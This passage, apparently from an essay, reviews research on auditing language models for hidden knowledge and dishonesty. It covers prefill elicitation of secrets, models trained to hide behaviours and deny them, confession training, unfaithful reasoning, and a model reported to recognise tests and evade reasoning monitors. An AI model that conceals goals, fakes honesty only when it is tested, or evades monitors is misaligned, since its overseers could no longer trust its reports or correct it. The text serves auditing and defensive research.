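Another way to test elicitation is to give a model a secret and see whether an auditor can get it out. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. One model gave hints about a secret word, one followed instructions written in a code, and one answered as if it knew the user's gender.

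The most successful methods did not need access to the model's internals. In one, researchers wrote the opening words of a confession, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, they had the model write the user's next message, since training had taught it to keep the secret only in its own replies. With these methods, auditors uncovered the coded instructions and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. They mostly failed to uncover the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed it. Methods that read activations also helped, but less.

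The auditors knew what sort of secret to look for, and in the gender test had to choose between only two answers. This matters less for a simulated reflection, because inspectors would also have a yes-or-no question about each sub-debate. They could begin the simulator's answer with "If real people had debated this, they would have" and see how the simulator continued. But the continuation might be a guess at what usually follows such words, so inspectors would have to test the method on briefs that panels had already discussed.

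Auditors do worse when they don't know what they are looking for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly opposing AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator interviewed each model and could make ten guesses. It found the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation and 58.0% of the time with the best extra tool, in which another model wrote many varied openings for the audited model to continue.

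The training method made a large difference. With that tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool's advantage over ordinary conversation largely disappeared on models that had learned from demonstrations and then received the tougher of two kinds of training against confessing. Tools for reading activations helped on some of the easier models, but steering activations towards honesty reduced the investigator's success to 22.3%. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might have made better use of the evidence. Still, an unintended slant would probably resemble a behaviour learned from examples more than one learned from a written description.

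### Training for honest reports

Developers can train a model to report information that they would otherwise have to extract. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, a model gives its answer and then writes a separate confession. The developers reward the confession only for honesty, so admitting to a broken instruction doesn't reduce the model's reward. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this as a share of all cases, including those without misbehaviour. If the model had misbehaved in only a tenth of cases, it would have failed to confess almost half of its misbehaviour.

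Training a model to be honest about one subject can make it more honest about another. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained models to make factual errors and then admit them, and found that the models became more likely to confess hidden objectives under interrogation. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training a second persona inside the model to report what the main one knows, on the theory that the second persona has better access to the model's internal states than an outside decoder.

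In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of a model to have different known behaviours, then trained a single add-on that made all of the copies describe what they had learned. The add-on also worked on models trained in very different ways. Developers of a simulator could use this method with little change. They could train one copy whose devout participants give in too easily, another whose young participants distrust AI too much, and so on. They could then train an add-on to name each copy's slant, and attach that add-on to the real simulator. Nobody knows whether it would reveal a slant that the developers had not planted.

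All these methods need examples in which the trainers can tell an honest report from a dishonest one. For a simulated reflection, those examples come from panels of living people, which brings back the problem of the two reporters that agree in year 5 and differ in year 140. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to get past this limit by telling the model during training how good each evaluation is, so that users can later ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. Developers could label each result as checked by one panel, five panels, or five panels with full transcripts, and then ask for the result of a perfect check. The model might extrapolate to what people would really conclude, or to what a very thorough inspector would believe.

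Internal evidence might help separate those possibilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes models trained to make decisions for fictitious characters according to hidden preferences. After long training, some models could describe those preferences accurately without being trained to do so. In these models, the internal components that mattered for making the decisions were more similar to those that mattered for describing the preferences. Inspectors could check for the same similarity between the components a simulator uses to forecast panels and those it uses to answer questions about year 140. If the components differed, inspectors would have reason to doubt the answers. Similarity would be weaker evidence of honesty than in that experiment, because a simulator might use similar components to predict what inspectors will believe.

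### Reasoning that may not have produced the verdict

One simple method is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Cooney and colleagues had GPT-5.5 Pro judge whether models were lying from their reasoning and answers. On the models trained to conceal something, its balanced accuracy was 0.82, much higher than any probe's. But the researchers had kept only lies where the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about a model that leaves the belief out of its reasoning.

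Earlier studies reviewed by Kasat and colleagues found that models often explain their answers without mentioning what influenced them. Even models trained to reason at length, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, did this. In the moral dilemmas Kasat and colleagues tested, the mismatch between justification and choice was largest in medium-sized models and smallest in the largest reasoning models, so it may shrink with better training.

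Sealed monologues test whether the participants' words to each other affect the vote. Inspectors could similarly test whether the simulator's private reasoning affects the vote by editing that reasoning. For instance, the simulator might write that devout participants will accept succession because their scripture allows people to appoint stewards. Inspectors could replace this with a note that the scripture forbids it, then let the simulator continue. If the vote is still nine to three, the stated reason probably did not produce it, although the vote might also have stayed the same because other reasons were each enough on their own.

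### Simulators that recognise a test

A simulator might also answer honestly only when it recognises a test. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Cooney and colleagues list this among the problems that one has to solve to argue convincingly about a model's beliefs.

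In a simulated reflection, the briefs show which answers people can check. Testers could recruit people like those in a brief set in year 5, but not people like those in a brief set in year 140. A simulator could learn to be accurate on the checkable answers and careless on the rest without any plan to deceive, because only the checkable ones affected its training. Removing the dates would not help much, since a participant who has never lived under a human government is clearly not alive today.

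Inspectors can at least avoid giving the simulator new signs that it is being tested. If they can reproduce the original run bit for bit, they can rerun a sub-debate and read the same activations that produced the recorded vote. Unlike interviews and follow-up questions, this gives the simulator no new text that could reveal a test. Developers should also keep some probes out of the simulator's training, because a simulator trained until a probe stops flagging it may have learned only to avoid that probe.

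### When the simulator is mistaken

With a reliable reporter, inspectors could check every sub-debate using some computation. They could ask which verdicts real people would have reversed, even in centuries that no panel can assess, and which questions real people would have raised that are missing from the record. They could also ask directly about the final conclusion. If the reporter's answer was that most real populations would reject AI succession, inspectors would have little reason to trust a record that ended in acceptance.

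But the reporter can pass on only what the simulator has learned. If the simulator's best estimate is that devout people give up their objection after four polite exchanges, an honest reporter will repeat that estimate. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) illustrates this limit with two models that were equally hostile in their behaviour. One concealed its hostility, and the other had a rationalisation for it that its internal states represented as sincere. A probe applied to each model's own responses flagged the first model 100% of the time and the second 0%.

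When living people can discuss a brief, human panels and a reporter together can show which kind of fault a simulator has. Suppose the simulated group drops its religious objection and most human panels keep it. If the reporter predicted the panels' votes, the simulator had the right estimate and did not use it, so the developers should change how it writes debates. If the reporter's answer matched the simulated record instead, the simulator probably models devout people inaccurately, and the developers need better data about them. In year 140 there are no panels, so the developers could not tell an honest mistake from a true answer.
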